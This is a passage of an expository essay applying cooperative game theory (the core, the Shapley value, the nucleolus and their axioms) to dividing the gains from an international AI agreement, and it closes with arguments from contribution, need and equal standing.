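A division should be in the core, the argument goes, because otherwise some group can earn more by leaving. That group will leave, the agreement will collapse, and C may end up with less than it would have received under an agreement that promised it a smaller share. The argument assumes that groups can leave, that their members can agree among themselves, that they know what they would earn, and that they can pay one another in a common currency.

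Leaving might be expensive. A developer that has built data centres in C can't take them with it, and a treaty could include penalties. If leaving cost A and B 10, they could earn only 86 without C, and C's maximum in the core would rise from 4 to 14. So negotiators can change the core by changing the cost of leaving, but it is hard to find someone to enforce a penalty against the most powerful parties.

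The members of a group that leaves would also have to agree on how to divide what they earn. A and B might not trust each other enough to do so, and competition law might forbid some deals between companies. A deal might also not last. In the example with three blocs, a bloc that leaves the equal split to earn 40 could be the next one left out, so it might reasonably prefer to keep its 33.3. Under the core, any immediate gain from leaving counts as a reason to leave, even if the bloc foresees that it could lose that gain later.

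A small mistake about what a group would earn by leaving can prevent an agreement. If A and B believe that they could earn 101 without C, no division of 100 will satisfy them, even if they could really earn only 96. Choosing a division that is in the core on the best available estimates therefore doesn't guarantee stability. A division that leaves every group some margin is safer, which is a point in favour of the least core.

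The lack of a common currency damages the argument less, because the core can be defined without one. Serrano describes a more general version in which each coalition has a set of possible outcomes for its members instead of a single number. Scarf proved in 1967 that a suitable balancing condition still guarantees a non-empty core. But finding a division is harder in practice, because A can't necessarily use money to compensate C for a loss of security or political influence.

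If all four assumptions hold, there is a limit on what the parties can promise one another, but it doesn't follow that C deserves only 4. Someone who thinks C should get 20 could try to make C harder to do without, for example by getting its members to withhold energy and data together. If A and B could then earn only 80 alone, a payment of 20 would be in the core. A could also give C some of its own share. The theory assumes that A cares only about its own payment, but a government or a company can also care about what others get.

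Bezalel Peleg defended the core in the 1980s without relying on threats. He showed that, among games where the core isn't empty, it is the only solution that satisfies four conditions. The solution must always contain at least one division, and it must give each player at least what that player could earn alone. Adding an acceptable division of one game to an acceptable division of another must give an acceptable division of the combined game. The fourth condition, consistency, is the one Serrano considers central. It requires that if some players take their payments and leave, the division of what is left among the remaining players is still acceptable under the same rule.

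For example, suppose A and B get 48 each and C takes its 4 and leaves the negotiations. A and B now have 96 to divide. A could still hire C for 4 and earn 40, so it can secure 36 without B, while B can secure nothing without A. The split of 48 each gives both at least what they could secure separately, so they have no reason to reopen it. This stability would be useful for an AI agreement that countries sign at different times, as long as those that sign early remain willing to cooperate at the agreed price.

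## The Shapley value and payment by contribution

The rest of the world (C) adds 40 if it joins the leading developer and its home state (A), but only 4 if A has already partnered with the chip-making bloc (B). In the core, C can receive at most 4, regardless of the 40 it would add to A alone. The Shapley value uses both figures because it averages what a player adds over every order in which the players could join.

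| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 96 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **56** | **36** | **8** |

With more players it is quicker to go through the coalitions than the orders. If |S| is the number of players in coalition S and *n* is the number of players in the game, player *i* gets

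φᵢ = Σ (over every S that includes *i*) [(|S| − 1)! (*n* − |S|)! / *n*!] × [v(S) − v(S without *i*)].

The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order, player *i* arrives just after the other members of S. For C, that probability is 1/6 for joining A alone and 1/3 for joining A and B, so C gets 40/6 + 4/3 = 8. Five sixths of that payment comes from a partnership with A alone, which A would have little reason to form while B is available.

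A and B together get 92, but they could earn 96 without C. The Shapley value is therefore outside the core here, and C's share of 8 is twice the most it could get in the core. This doesn't make the division unfair, but a treaty based on it would have to reduce A and B's joint earnings from leaving by at least 4.

The Shapley value is also less extreme than the core when one side of a market is slightly scarcer than the other. In the example with one supplier of a chip-making tool and two equally good developers, the supplier adds 100 unless it arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders. A developer adds 100 only if it arrives second, after the supplier, which happens in one order out of six. So the supplier gets two thirds of the 100 and each developer gets one sixth. With 1,000 suppliers and 1,001 developers, the core gives the suppliers everything. Under the Shapley value, each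 supplier gets about 51 and each developer about 49, so miscounting the players by one would hardly change the division.

### Shapley's four conditions

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies four conditions, called axioms. Serrano finds the result surprising because none of them suggests marginal contributions, except possibly the one about null players.

Efficiency requires the parties to pay out everything the grand coalition earns. Serrano points out that this is efficient in the economic sense only if no other grouping would earn more. If including C caused so many delays that the three together earned only 90, they would still have to divide 90, even though A and B could earn 96 without C. Paying out everything also leaves nothing for outsiders whom AI harms, unless the parties set money aside for them before calculating the total.

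Symmetry requires equal pay for two players who add the same amount to every coalition. Two countries that could supply the same electricity to the same data centres would get the same payment, even if one is rich and has five million people and the other is poor and has two hundred million. The rule stops a powerful state from demanding more for the same contribution. But anyone who thinks that population or need should count will want to treat the two countries differently.

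A null player adds nothing to any coalition, and under the third condition it receives nothing. A poor country with no chip industry, no spare electricity and few customers who can afford AI might be a null player. The condition seems reasonable among business partners, but it conflicts with the view that everyone is entitled to benefit from advanced technology. Some variants of the Shapley value drop it so that null players receive a share.

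Additivity requires that what each player gets from two games combined equal the sum of what that player gets from each game separately. Suppose A, B and C also sign a drug discovery agreement worth 20, which needs only A's models and C's patient records. A and C get 10 each from it. Together with their shares of the first agreement, A gets 66, B 36 and C 18, and they must get the same totals if they negotiate both agreements as a package.

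The proof that only one rule satisfies all four conditions relies heavily on additivity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, outlines the argument. Any game is a sum of pieces, each of which counts only when every member of a particular group is present. In the running example, A and B produce 96 and A and C produce 40. The three players would earn 136 if both partnerships could operate at full strength, but they earn only 100, so the piece for all three is −36. Within each piece, players outside the group are null players and get nothing, while symmetry and efficiency require an equal split among the members.

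| Piece | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 when A and B are present | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 40 when A and C are present | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| −36 when all three are present | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| **Total** | **56** | **36** | **8** |

Each of these splits looks fair by itself. Their sum is less clearly fair, because C bears as much of the 36 as B does, although A and C together would have produced less than half as much as A and B.

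Additivity is the hardest of the four conditions to defend morally. Suppose a negotiator wants to give C more of the drug money because C got so little from the first agreement. Many people would find that fair, but it violates additivity. Serrano thinks additivity has the least moral content of the four and describes it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects that the sum of two games isn't especially meaningful, and quotes a textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein that calls the condition "mathematically convenient". In AI, the sum may not describe a possible situation. If both agreements needed the same chips, the parties couldn't earn the full amount from each.

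But there is a practical argument for additivity. In the earlier case, A and B could earn either 96 or 70 without C, with equal probability. The Shapley value gives C 8 if they could earn 96 and 16.7 if they could earn 70, an average of 12.3. C also gets 12.3 if the parties apply the rule to the expected worth of 83. This follows from a slightly stronger form of additivity that covers weighted averages of games. Parties that don't mind risk would then have no reason to argue over whether to fix the payments now or wait until they know more.

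### Pay that depends on a player's own contributions

The Shapley value can be derived without additivity. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the null player condition with one requirement, strong monotonicity. If a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its pay must not fall, whatever happens to the other players. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this requirement.

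Strong monotonicity implies that a player's pay can depend only on its own marginal contributions. If these are the same in two games, its pay can't be lower in either, so it must be equal in both. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this implies the null player condition. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, symmetry and efficiency give every player 0. A null player in any other game also contributes nothing to any coalition, so it must get 0 too.

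The requirement excludes a rule that divides the total in proportion to what each player adds to the other two. Suppose that C discovers a source of data that adds 20 to what A and C can earn, whether or not B takes part. A and C can now earn 60 together, and all three can earn 120. B's contributions haven't changed, since B still adds 96 when it joins A and 60 when it joins A and C. The Shapley value leaves B's pay at 36 and raises A's to 66 and C's to 18. The proportional rule would cut B's pay from 36.6 to 35.3, which would give B a reason to obstruct a discovery that makes the group richer.

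This result considerably strengthens the case for the Shapley value, because most people find it easier to accept that pay should follow contribution than that payoffs from separate games should add up. The published version, Young's *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), recommends the value particularly when the game keeps changing, as it certainly would with AI. But monotonicity can conflict with the core, and a player's marginal contribution is not the same as its effort or merit. A developer that works as hard as ever will contribute less to most coalitions once an equally good competitor appears.

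### Equal gains for every pair

The reciprocity condition for freely copied models, which game theorists call balanced contributions, requires any two players to gain equally from each other's participation. If the players must also divide the whole total, as they do with money, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets this condition.

To check this in the running example, we need to know what the remaining players would get if one were missing. Without C, A and B would get 48 each. Without B, A and C would get 20 each. Without A, nobody would get anything.

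| Pair | Gain of the first from the second | Gain of the second from the first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 56 − 20 = 36 | 36 − 0 = 36 |
| A and C | 56 − 48 = 8 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| B and C | 36 − 48 = −12 | 8 − 20 = −12 |

B and C compete to be A's partner, so each gets 12 less than it would without the other. A is indispensable, but it can't justify a larger share by threatening to walk out on B, because A and B would each lose 36. This reciprocity adds to the case for fairness and is valuable in negotiations where one side could otherwise exploit the other's dependence.

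Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* derives balanced contributions from the principle that every meeting at which players plan their cooperation must benefit all its participants equally. It proves that exactly one rule satisfies this principle. If every group can meet, that rule gives the Shapley value, but some groups may be unable to meet. Suppose that A and B have already agreed to split their 96 equally. If A then meets C separately, A and C gain 8 each and B loses 12, which gives the Shapley value of 56, 36 and 8. If C can only join a meeting of all three, the players share the extra 4 equally. C then gets 1.3 and A and B get 49.3 each, which is in the core. C therefore gets most of its 8 only if it can negotiate with A without B.

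The principle also requires comparing one player's gains with another's, as Myerson acknowledges. Equal amounts of money may not bring equal benefits. If a dollar does four times as much good in C as in A, then equal benefits from a partnership worth 40 would mean 32 for A and 8 for C. The poorer party would get less because it needs the money more. Supporters of benefit sharing would presumably want the opposite, so equal gains in money may suit them better, even though they are harder to justify as equal treatment.

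Bargaining between self-interested players can also produce the Shapley value. Serrano describes a procedure that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1996. A randomly chosen player proposes a division, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. In the simplest version, a proposer whose offer fails leaves with nothing and the others continue without it. If A proposes, it can keep all 100, because B and C would earn nothing without A. If B proposes, it has to offer A and C the 20 each that they would expect without B, and it keeps 60. If C proposes, it has to offer A and B 48 each, and it keeps 4. On average, A gets 56, B 36 and C 8.

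Under this procedure, A and B have no opportunity to leave together, which also explains how the outcome can be outside the core. A would have to risk being excluded from an agreement that is worth nothing without A. It is hard to see why A would agree to such rules if it had any say in them.

### When the Shapley value is in the core

A game is convex if a player always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one within it. Shapley proved in *Cores of Convex Games* that the core of such a game is never empty and that it contains the Shapley value. *Encouraging the Grand Coalition in Convex Cooperative Games* (Andreescu and Šunić, 2009) proves that no player prefers a smaller coalition to the grand coalition if the Shapley value determines the payments in both. The running example isn't convex, because C adds 40 to A but only 4 to A and B. Under the Shapley value, B gets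 48 without C and 36 with it, so B would rather keep C out.

How far the example is from stability depends mainly on the 96 that A and B can earn together. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, give exact tests for superadditive games with three players. When nobody can earn anything alone, the game is convex if the two most valuable pairs together earn no more than the grand coalition. In the example, this would limit A and B to 60. Even if the game isn't convex, the Shapley value is in the core exactly when the most valuable pair earns no more than the total minus a quarter of what the other two pairs earn. This would limit A and B to 100 − 40/4 = 90. Dehez and Pacini calculate that if all possible worths of the pairs are equally likely, the Shapley value is in the core in 64% of the games that have a core, and 30% of those games are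 convex. These percentages describe random games, so they aren't the probability that an AI agreement would be stable.

Economies of scale can make the AI game convex, because training a model has a large fixed cost that more customers can share. Suppose that training costs 50 and that each of three markets would pay 30 for the model. One market can't cover the cost, so it earns 0. Two markets earn 10 and all three earn 40. Each market adds more than the one before (0, then 10, then 30), so the game is convex. The Shapley value gives each market 13.3, and no market or pair could do better on its own. A pause on dangerous training runs could also be convex, because if any single outsider could ruin it, it is worth nothing until the last party joins.

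But convexity fails when players can replace one another, as the two developers in the supplier example can. In AI, chips, electricity and engineers make one another more useful, while rival developers are substitutes, as are rival energy suppliers. Convexity is therefore plausible for an agreement among parties that each bring something different, but much less plausible for one that includes competitors.

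In markets with very many tiny players, the core and the Shapley value can coincide even without convexity. Aumann and Shapley (1970), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV*, prove this for superadditive games in which, roughly, doubling a coalition doubles its worth. The theorem gives little reason to expect the same in AI, because a few very large parties dominate the industry and, if economies of scale are strong, doubling a coalition would more than double its worth.

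### A billion coalitions

Thirty states can form 2³⁰ coalitions (about 1.07 billion, counting the empty one) and can join in about 2.7 × 10³² orders. A computer can add up a billion terms, but someone has to supply the coalition values used to calculate them.

Sampling greatly reduces the arithmetic. An analyst can draw random orders, record what each state adds on arrival and average the results. One order of 30 states requires calculating 30 worths, so 10,000 orders require at most 300,000. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the running example, the estimate of C's share would typically be off by about 1.4 after 100 orders and 0.14 after 10,000. Proposals to pay the creators of training data by the Shapley value need similar shortcuts because they involve far more players.

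However, analysts can't learn from sampling what 17 particular states would earn from AI without the other 13. Nobody could study 300,000 such cases separately, so they would need a formula that estimates a coalition's worth from, say, its chips, electricity and customers. The choice of formula could matter more than the choice of division rule. States that make chips will get large shares if the formula treats those chips as irreplaceable, but smaller shares if it treats older chips and more electricity as a good substitute.

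The Shapley value averages a member's contributions to different coalitions, which softens the effect of a single mistake. If A and B could earn 86 without C, rather than the estimated 96, C's maximum in the core would rise by 10, while its Shapley value would rise by only 3.3. But if a formula estimated what each coalition could earn, its mistakes would probably not be independent. A formula that overestimated what chip-making states can do without the others would do so in thousands of coalitions, and averaging wouldn't cancel the error.

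## The nucleolus, and why no rule has every wanted property

Under the Shapley value, the leading developer with its home state (A) and the chip-making bloc (B) get 92 between them, which is 4 less than they could earn without the rest of the world (C). This shortfall is the pair's excess, or complaint. For a coalition S and a division *x*,

e(S, *x*) = v(S) − Σ xᵢ (over the members of S).

The excess is positive when S could earn more by leaving and negative when S gets more than it could earn by itself. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible. If several divisions tie, it minimizes the second-largest excess among them, then the third, and so on.

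In the running example, the payments always add up to 100, so we can write the excess of a pair in terms of what the third party gets.

| Coalition | Excess |
|---|---|
| C | −x_C |
| A and B | x_C − 4 |
| B | −x_B |
| A and C | x_B − 60 |
| A | −x_A |
| B and C | x_A − 100 |

C must get 2, as in the least core, because C's complaint and the joint complaint of A and B are then both −2. The least core allows B any amount from 2 to 58, but the nucleolus also minimizes the next-largest complaint, which is either B's or the joint complaint of A and C. Both equal −30 when B gets 30, which leaves 68 for A.

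The nucleolus gives B and C each half of what they add by joining the other two parties. B adds 60 and gets 30, while C adds 4 and gets 2. The 40 that A and C could earn together helps only A, by limiting what B can ask for. Under the Shapley value, most of C's payment of 8 came from that 40.

Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, prove that a nucleolus always exists and is unique. It exists because the largest excess changes continuously with the payments, so some imputation makes it as small as possible, and the same is true at each later step. It is unique because if two different divisions tied at every step, the division halfway between them would be better than both. Each coalition's excess under the halfway division would be the average of its excesses under the other two, and at the first place where those two excesses differ,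 the average is lower than the larger one.

The nucleolus is also in the core whenever the core isn't empty. No coalition has a positive excess in a core division, and the nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, so its largest excess can't be positive either. The nucleolus can therefore be as harsh as the core. With one supplier and two interchangeable developers, it gives the supplier all 100 and the developers nothing. If the core is empty, the nucleolus still gives an answer, such as 33.3 each for the three equally strong blocs.

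The nucleolus requires fewer figures than the Shapley value. Iñarra and colleagues cite a proof that at most 2(*n* − 1) coalitions determine it. In the running example, those are the four coalitions whose complaints we balanced. With thirty states there would be at most 58, out of about a billion. There is no general way to know in advance which ones they are, and a mistake about one of them can change the payments a lot. If A and B could earn 86 without C instead of 96, C's payment would rise from 2 to 7.

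### Splitting the difference in every pair

Iñarra and colleagues compare the nucleolus to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging a society by how it treats its worst-off members, with coalitions as the members. It isn't obvious why coalitions should get this consideration, since only people benefit from the money. A better argument for the nucleolus is consistency, the property Peleg used to defend the core.

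Suppose C takes its 2 and leaves the negotiations, but remains willing to work with either of the others for that price. A and B have 98 left to divide. Without B, A could hire C for 2 and earn 40, which leaves A with 38. B could secure nothing without A. If they split the remaining 60 equally, A gets 68 and B gets 30, exactly what the nucleolus gave them. The other two pairs pass the same test:

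| Pair still negotiating | Amount to divide | What each could secure without the other | Remainder, split equally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98 | 38 and 0 | 60 | 68 and 30 |
| A and C | 70 | 66 and 0 | 4 | 68 and 2 |
| B and C | 32 | 28 and 0 | 4 | 30 and 2 |

A. I. Sobolev proved in 1975 that the nucleolus is the only rule that always selects exactly one division and satisfies consistency and two milder conditions, anonymity and covariance. Anonymity means that the division does not depend on the players' names. Covariance means that if the parties change the currency, every payment is converted at the same rate, and if a player brings in a fixed sum of its own, its payment rises by that sum. Strictly speaking, the theorem is about a version of the nucleolus that may pay a player less than it could earn alone, but the two versions coincide in superadditive games.

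The Shapley value fails this test. If C left with a fixed payment of 8, A could secure 32 without B, and splitting the remainder equally would give A 62 and B 30 instead of 56 and 36. The Shapley value passes Hart and Mas-Colell's test, which lets C's payment change. If A worked with C alone, A would have to pay C its Shapley value in that partnership, which is 20. A could then secure only 20 without B, and splitting the other 72 equally gives A 56 and B 36. The choice between the tests depends on whether a party that signs early must accept the same payment if the others fail to agree. A treaty with fixed payments is closer to the first test.

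### Three creditors in the Talmud

The best-known evidence that people have found the nucleolus fair comes from the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary. In one of its cases, three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate too small to pay them all.

| Estate | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
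| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row is an equal division and the third is proportional to the claims, but the second is neither. Some scholars attributed the second row to a copying error. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes 1,500 years of literature on which rule produced these divisions.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published a solution in 1985. They first modelled the three estates as cooperative games and found that the nucleolus gave exactly the Talmud's numbers. They later found explanations that don't need game theory. One comes from another Talmudic case, in which one person claims all of a garment and another claims half. The second person concedes half, so the first gets that half, and they split the disputed half equally. The first therefore gets three quarters and the second one quarter.

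Every pair of creditors in the table divides its joint payment in this way. When the estate is 200, the two smaller creditors get 125 together. The creditor who claims 100 concedes the remaining 25 to the other. The other claims more than 125, so concedes nothing. They split the disputed 100 equally, so they get 50 and 75. The two larger creditors get 150 together, and since each claims at least that much, they get 75 each.

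Aumann and Maschler proved that only one rule treats every pair like this, the nucleolus of a game in which a coalition's worth is whatever would be left of the estate after paying all the other creditors in full. With an estate of 200, the two larger creditors are together worth 100, and every other group short of all three is worth nothing. The smallest creditor's complaint equals the joint complaint of the other two when the smallest receives 50, which leaves 75 for each of the others. The Shapley value of the same game would give the smallest creditor 33.3 and the others 83.3 each.

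The Talmudic authorities can't have known about the nucleolus, so the match is good evidence that it expresses an idea of fairness that people can reach in other ways. But the creditors' claims were already settled and there was just too little money to pay them, whereas the parties dividing the gains from AI disagree about the claims themselves. The analogy would fit better if a treaty had promised each party a fixed sum and profits were then too low to pay everyone in full.

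### When the total grows

Suppose A, B and C can earn 160 together instead of 100, but no smaller group can earn more than before. This could happen if shared safety standards opened markets that no smaller group could enter.

| Rule and total | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, 100 | 56 | 36 | 8 |
| Shapley value, 160 | 76 | 56 | 28 |
| Nucleolus, 100 | 68 | 30 | 2 |
| Nucleolus, 160 | 68 | 60 | 32 |

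Under the Shapley value, whichever party arrives last adds the extra 60. Each party is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 20 more. Under the nucleolus, B and C each get half of what they add to the other two parties. C now adds 64 instead of 4, and B adds 120 instead of 60, so each gains 30 and A gains nothing.

Under the nucleolus, A gets 68 for any total from 100 to 176. A's payment then starts to rise, and from 288 upwards all three parties get equal shares, whereas the Shapley value would still give A 48 more than C. The nucleolus moves towards equality because the amounts that pairs could earn by leaving matter less as the total grows.

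With four players, A can even lose when the total rises. Suppose A has three identical partners and can earn 60 with one of them, 90 with two and 100 with all three, while no group without A earns anything. The nucleolus gives each partner 5, half of the 10 that partner adds to the other three players, which leaves 85 for A. If the four can instead earn 110 together, and smaller groups earn the same as before, each partner adds 20 and gets 10. A then gets 80, so raising the total by 10 leaves A 5 worse off.

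Aggregate monotonicity requires that nobody lose when only the total grows. Nimrod Megiddo first showed that the nucleolus can violate it, using a nine-player game in 1974. In a Swedish study of water costs, an overrun would have lowered one group's bill under the nucleolus. *The nucleolus is not aggregate-monotonic on the domain of convex games* (Hokari, 2000) shows that violations can occur even in convex games, with as few as four players.

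This matters for AI because states would have to agree on a rule before they knew the gains. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, make the same point about public works. Partners usually choose a method before they know the final cost, and they give up their alternatives once they commit. The method should therefore give sensible results for a range of totals while the alternatives stay fixed. A developer that expected to lose 5 from a better result would have a reason to hold back research or delay a release.

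The problem arises when the extra gains require everyone's participation, and those are the gains a worldwide agreement is supposed to create. It doesn't arise if every group's worth rises in the same proportion, because every payment then rises in that proportion too.

In *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, Tauman and Zapechelnyuk dispute the requirement itself and describe a four-player game, from a class of economic settings, in which they find it unappealing. Their view has some merit in the running example too. B and C are as necessary as A for the extra 60, so A's strong position in smaller partnerships counts for less than before. That might justify giving A a smaller percentage, but it is harder to see why it would justify taking money away from A, and A would have to agree to the rule.

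The parties could get around the problem by signing a separate agreement about the extra 60. Since nobody can earn any of it without both of the others, the nucleolus of that agreement gives each party 20. A would then get 88 in total instead of 68. The nucleolus therefore isn't additive, and A would have a strong reason to keep the two agreements separate.

### The core against monotonicity

Coalitional monotonicity requires that if one coalition's worth rises and all other worths stay the same, no member of that coalition loses. Aggregate monotonicity is the special case in which the coalition contains everyone. The Shapley value satisfies Young's strong monotonicity, which implies the other two.

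With four or more players, no rule that always selects a core division can satisfy coalitional monotonicity. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* proves this for five or more players, and Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extend the result to four. For three players, they find infinitely many rules that satisfy both requirements.

In *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, Izquierdo and Rafels give a short proof that works with the earlier example of two suppliers and two developers. Each supplier can earn 100 with either developer. All four can earn 200 in two partnerships, but any three can earn only 100, because one of them has no partner.

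Suppose a rule always selects a core division and is coalitionally monotonic. Suppose the two suppliers and the first developer then find a way to earn 200 without the second developer, while all other worths stay the same. The three must now get at least 200, which is the whole total, so the second developer gets nothing. But either supplier could still earn 100 with the second developer, so each supplier must get at least 100. The first developer therefore also gets nothing, even though it belongs to the group that has become more productive. By coalitional monotonicity, the change can't have reduced the first developer's share, so the rule must have given it nothing in the original game as well.

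The same argument works for each of the other three players if we raise the worth of a different group of three each time. The rule must therefore have given all four players nothing in the original game, but they had 200 to divide, so no such rule exists. The proof extends to larger games by adding null players, who get nothing in the core. Izquierdo and Rafels also show that the impossibility remains even if the rule can recommend several core divisions instead of one.

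In the original game, the nucleolus and the Shapley value both give each player 50. After the change, they solve the conflict in opposite ways:

| After the change | Each supplier | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 58.3 | 58.3 | 25 |

Under the nucleolus, the first developer's payoff falls by 50 even though its group of three can now earn more. The Shapley value raises that developer's payoff by 8.3, but the group gets only 175 in total and could earn 200 by leaving. Under the nucleolus, the group's total rises from 150 to 200. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, use the term weak coalitional monotonicity for the requirement that a group's total payoff not fall when only that group becomes able to earn more. They note that nearly every rule in the literature satisfies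 it. The first developer still loses under the nucleolus unless the suppliers agree to compensate it.

The conflict also arises in practice. Csóka and Pintér (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, find that banks and insurers can't always combine the core with strong monotonicity when they divide financial risk among their units. Maschler advised giving up the core, and the nucleolus with it, if incentives to improve matter most. For AI, this seems right when agreements are easy to enforce and the parties' future efforts matter a great deal. If the parties can easily leave, they may do so before a rule outside the core can reward anyone's efforts.

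The conflict does not arise in some kinds of games. In convex games, the Shapley value is in the core, and it is coalitionally monotonic as long as the changes leave the game convex. Iñarra and colleagues also describe a variant of the nucleolus that has both properties in convex games and in games with a veto player. If A is indispensable, as in the running example, the parties could use a rule with both properties. The proof of the conflict relies on suppliers and developers that can replace one another, so the conflict becomes more likely as more developers catch up with the leader.

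### Partial repairs

Aggregate monotonicity is easier to achieve. The per-capita nucleolus satisfies it by dividing each coalition's excess by its number of members before comparing the excesses. In the running example, A gets 69.3, B 29.3 and C 1.3. If the total rises to 160, each gets 20 more.

To see why, suppose each player gets an equal share of the increase, which is 20. Every single player's complaint and every pair's complaint per member then fall by 20. The order of the complaints doesn't change, so adding 20 to each payment in the old best division gives the new best one. Young and colleagues use this argument to prove that the per-capita nucleolus always shares changes in the total equally, but they question whether that is fair when the players' stakes are very different. C would get a third of the increase after receiving little more than 1% of the original total, which supporters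 of benefit sharing might welcome but A might not.

When the core is empty, the per-capita nucleolus can also make null players pay. Suppose a country that contributes nothing joins the three blocs that can earn 80 in pairs and 100 together. The per-capita nucleolus gives each bloc 35 and charges the country 5 to reduce the blocs' incentive to leave. The parties could rule this out by requiring that no party get less than it could earn alone.

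Young and colleagues prefer the proportional nucleolus, which measures a complaint as a fraction of the coalition's worth. It divides any increase in proportion to what the players already get. Its serious drawback for AI is that it can give one player everything. The only smaller coalitions with any worth in the running example are A's partnerships with B and with C. A belongs to both, so paying A reduces both complaints at once, and the rule gives A all 100. In an example with three towns, it likewise gives the entire $1.6 million saving from a joint water system to the one town that the other two need.

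Neither repair is coalitionally monotonic, since both select core divisions. But *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that a rule can combine the core with aggregate monotonicity while giving null players nothing, treating identical players equally, and giving each player at least what it could earn alone. A treaty using such a rule could protect every party against losing from a larger total, but it couldn't always protect a group's members from losing when their own group can earn more.

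The table compares the main rules. "No" means that a rule fails in some games. Because the core can contain many divisions, it passes a monotonicity test if, for every core division in the old game, the new game has one that leaves no protected player worse off.

| Property | Core | Shapley value | Nucleolus | Per-capita nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the core whenever the core isn't empty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
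| Always exactly one division | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody loses if only the total grows | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No member loses if only its coalition's worth grows | No | Yes | No | No |
| No player loses if its own contributions rise or stay the same | No | Yes | No | No |
| Null players get nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the core isn't empty |
| Additive | Only in part: core divisions of two games add up to one of the combined game | Yes | No | No |
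| Consistent if those who leave keep their agreed price | Yes | No, but passes Hart and Mas-Colell's test | Yes | No |

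## Contribution, need and equal claims

Suppose the rest of the world (C) includes a group of poor countries, D, that add nothing to any coalition. If D negotiates as a separate party, it is a null player and gets nothing under the Shapley value, the nucleolus or any division in the core, whether the gains are 100 or 100,000.

### The case for paying only contributors

One argument for this result, based on reward, is that people are entitled to what they produce. D produced none of the gains, so D has no claim to them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh question the first premise. If inventors have an exclusive right to an invention, everyone else has a duty to leave it alone, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh find it hard to explain how one party's work could create that duty. But they accept that effort and skill can justify a larger share, so their objection removes the inventor's right to all the gains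 but not the right to more than others get.

The argument from incentives is that paying D leaves less for the contributors, who will then contribute less. Its strength depends on how much of the gain from an improvement a contributor would keep. Suppose A, the leading developer with its home state, finds a way to add 10 to every coalition it joins. Under the Shapley value, A keeps all 10. If A, C and the chip-making bloc (B) divided half of the total by the Shapley value and half equally, A would keep 6.7. With thirty parties under the same rule, A would keep about 5.2. A would still have an incentive to make the improvement, but a weaker one.

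The usual argument for the core is stability, a more practical reason. It limits what A and B will agree to pay D because they can leave, not because of what D deserves.

### Claims that don't depend on contribution

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The women the forceps could have helped had contributed nothing to the invention. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use this case to introduce an argument from need. They argue that everyone has a right to basic nutrition, health care and education, and that advanced technology is often the best feasible way to provide them. When states fail to do so, the duty passes to whoever is able to help, so people who lack these things have a claim on those who control the technology.

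Critics can object that rich governments could meet these needs out of other revenue. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that these governments could, but aren't doing so. They concede a second objection, that the claim ends once people's basic needs are met. Need therefore supports a fixed sum better than a percentage. If meeting everyone's basic needs cost 10, the claim would be to 10, whether the gains were 100 or 1,000.

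An argument from equal standing has no such limit. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where to be born, and it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, so those with better luck should use the gains from AI to narrow the gap. The philosopher Robert Nozick and others would object that unfairness alone doesn't create a duty for people who have wronged nobody. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the rules of world trade and finance already shape everyone's prospects, so rich countries aren't bystanders. In *Null player neutrality in TU-games*, Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) criticise the null player condition on similar grounds, pointing out that it would justify excluding unemployed people from social security.

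Some people will lose from AI rather than merely miss out on its gains. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a company can use higher productivity to cut staff and keep the surplus. If those who profit by imposing losses on others owe them compensation, the company owes it to the workers it displaces. One objection is that carmakers didn't compensate horse breeders, and a market economy doesn't promise anyone a job. But if AI displaces workers in many occupations at once, they will have fewer other jobs to move to. Their losses also reduce the total gain. If the parties divide 100 while displaced workers lose 15, the world has gained only 85, and 15 of the 100 comes at the workers' expense.

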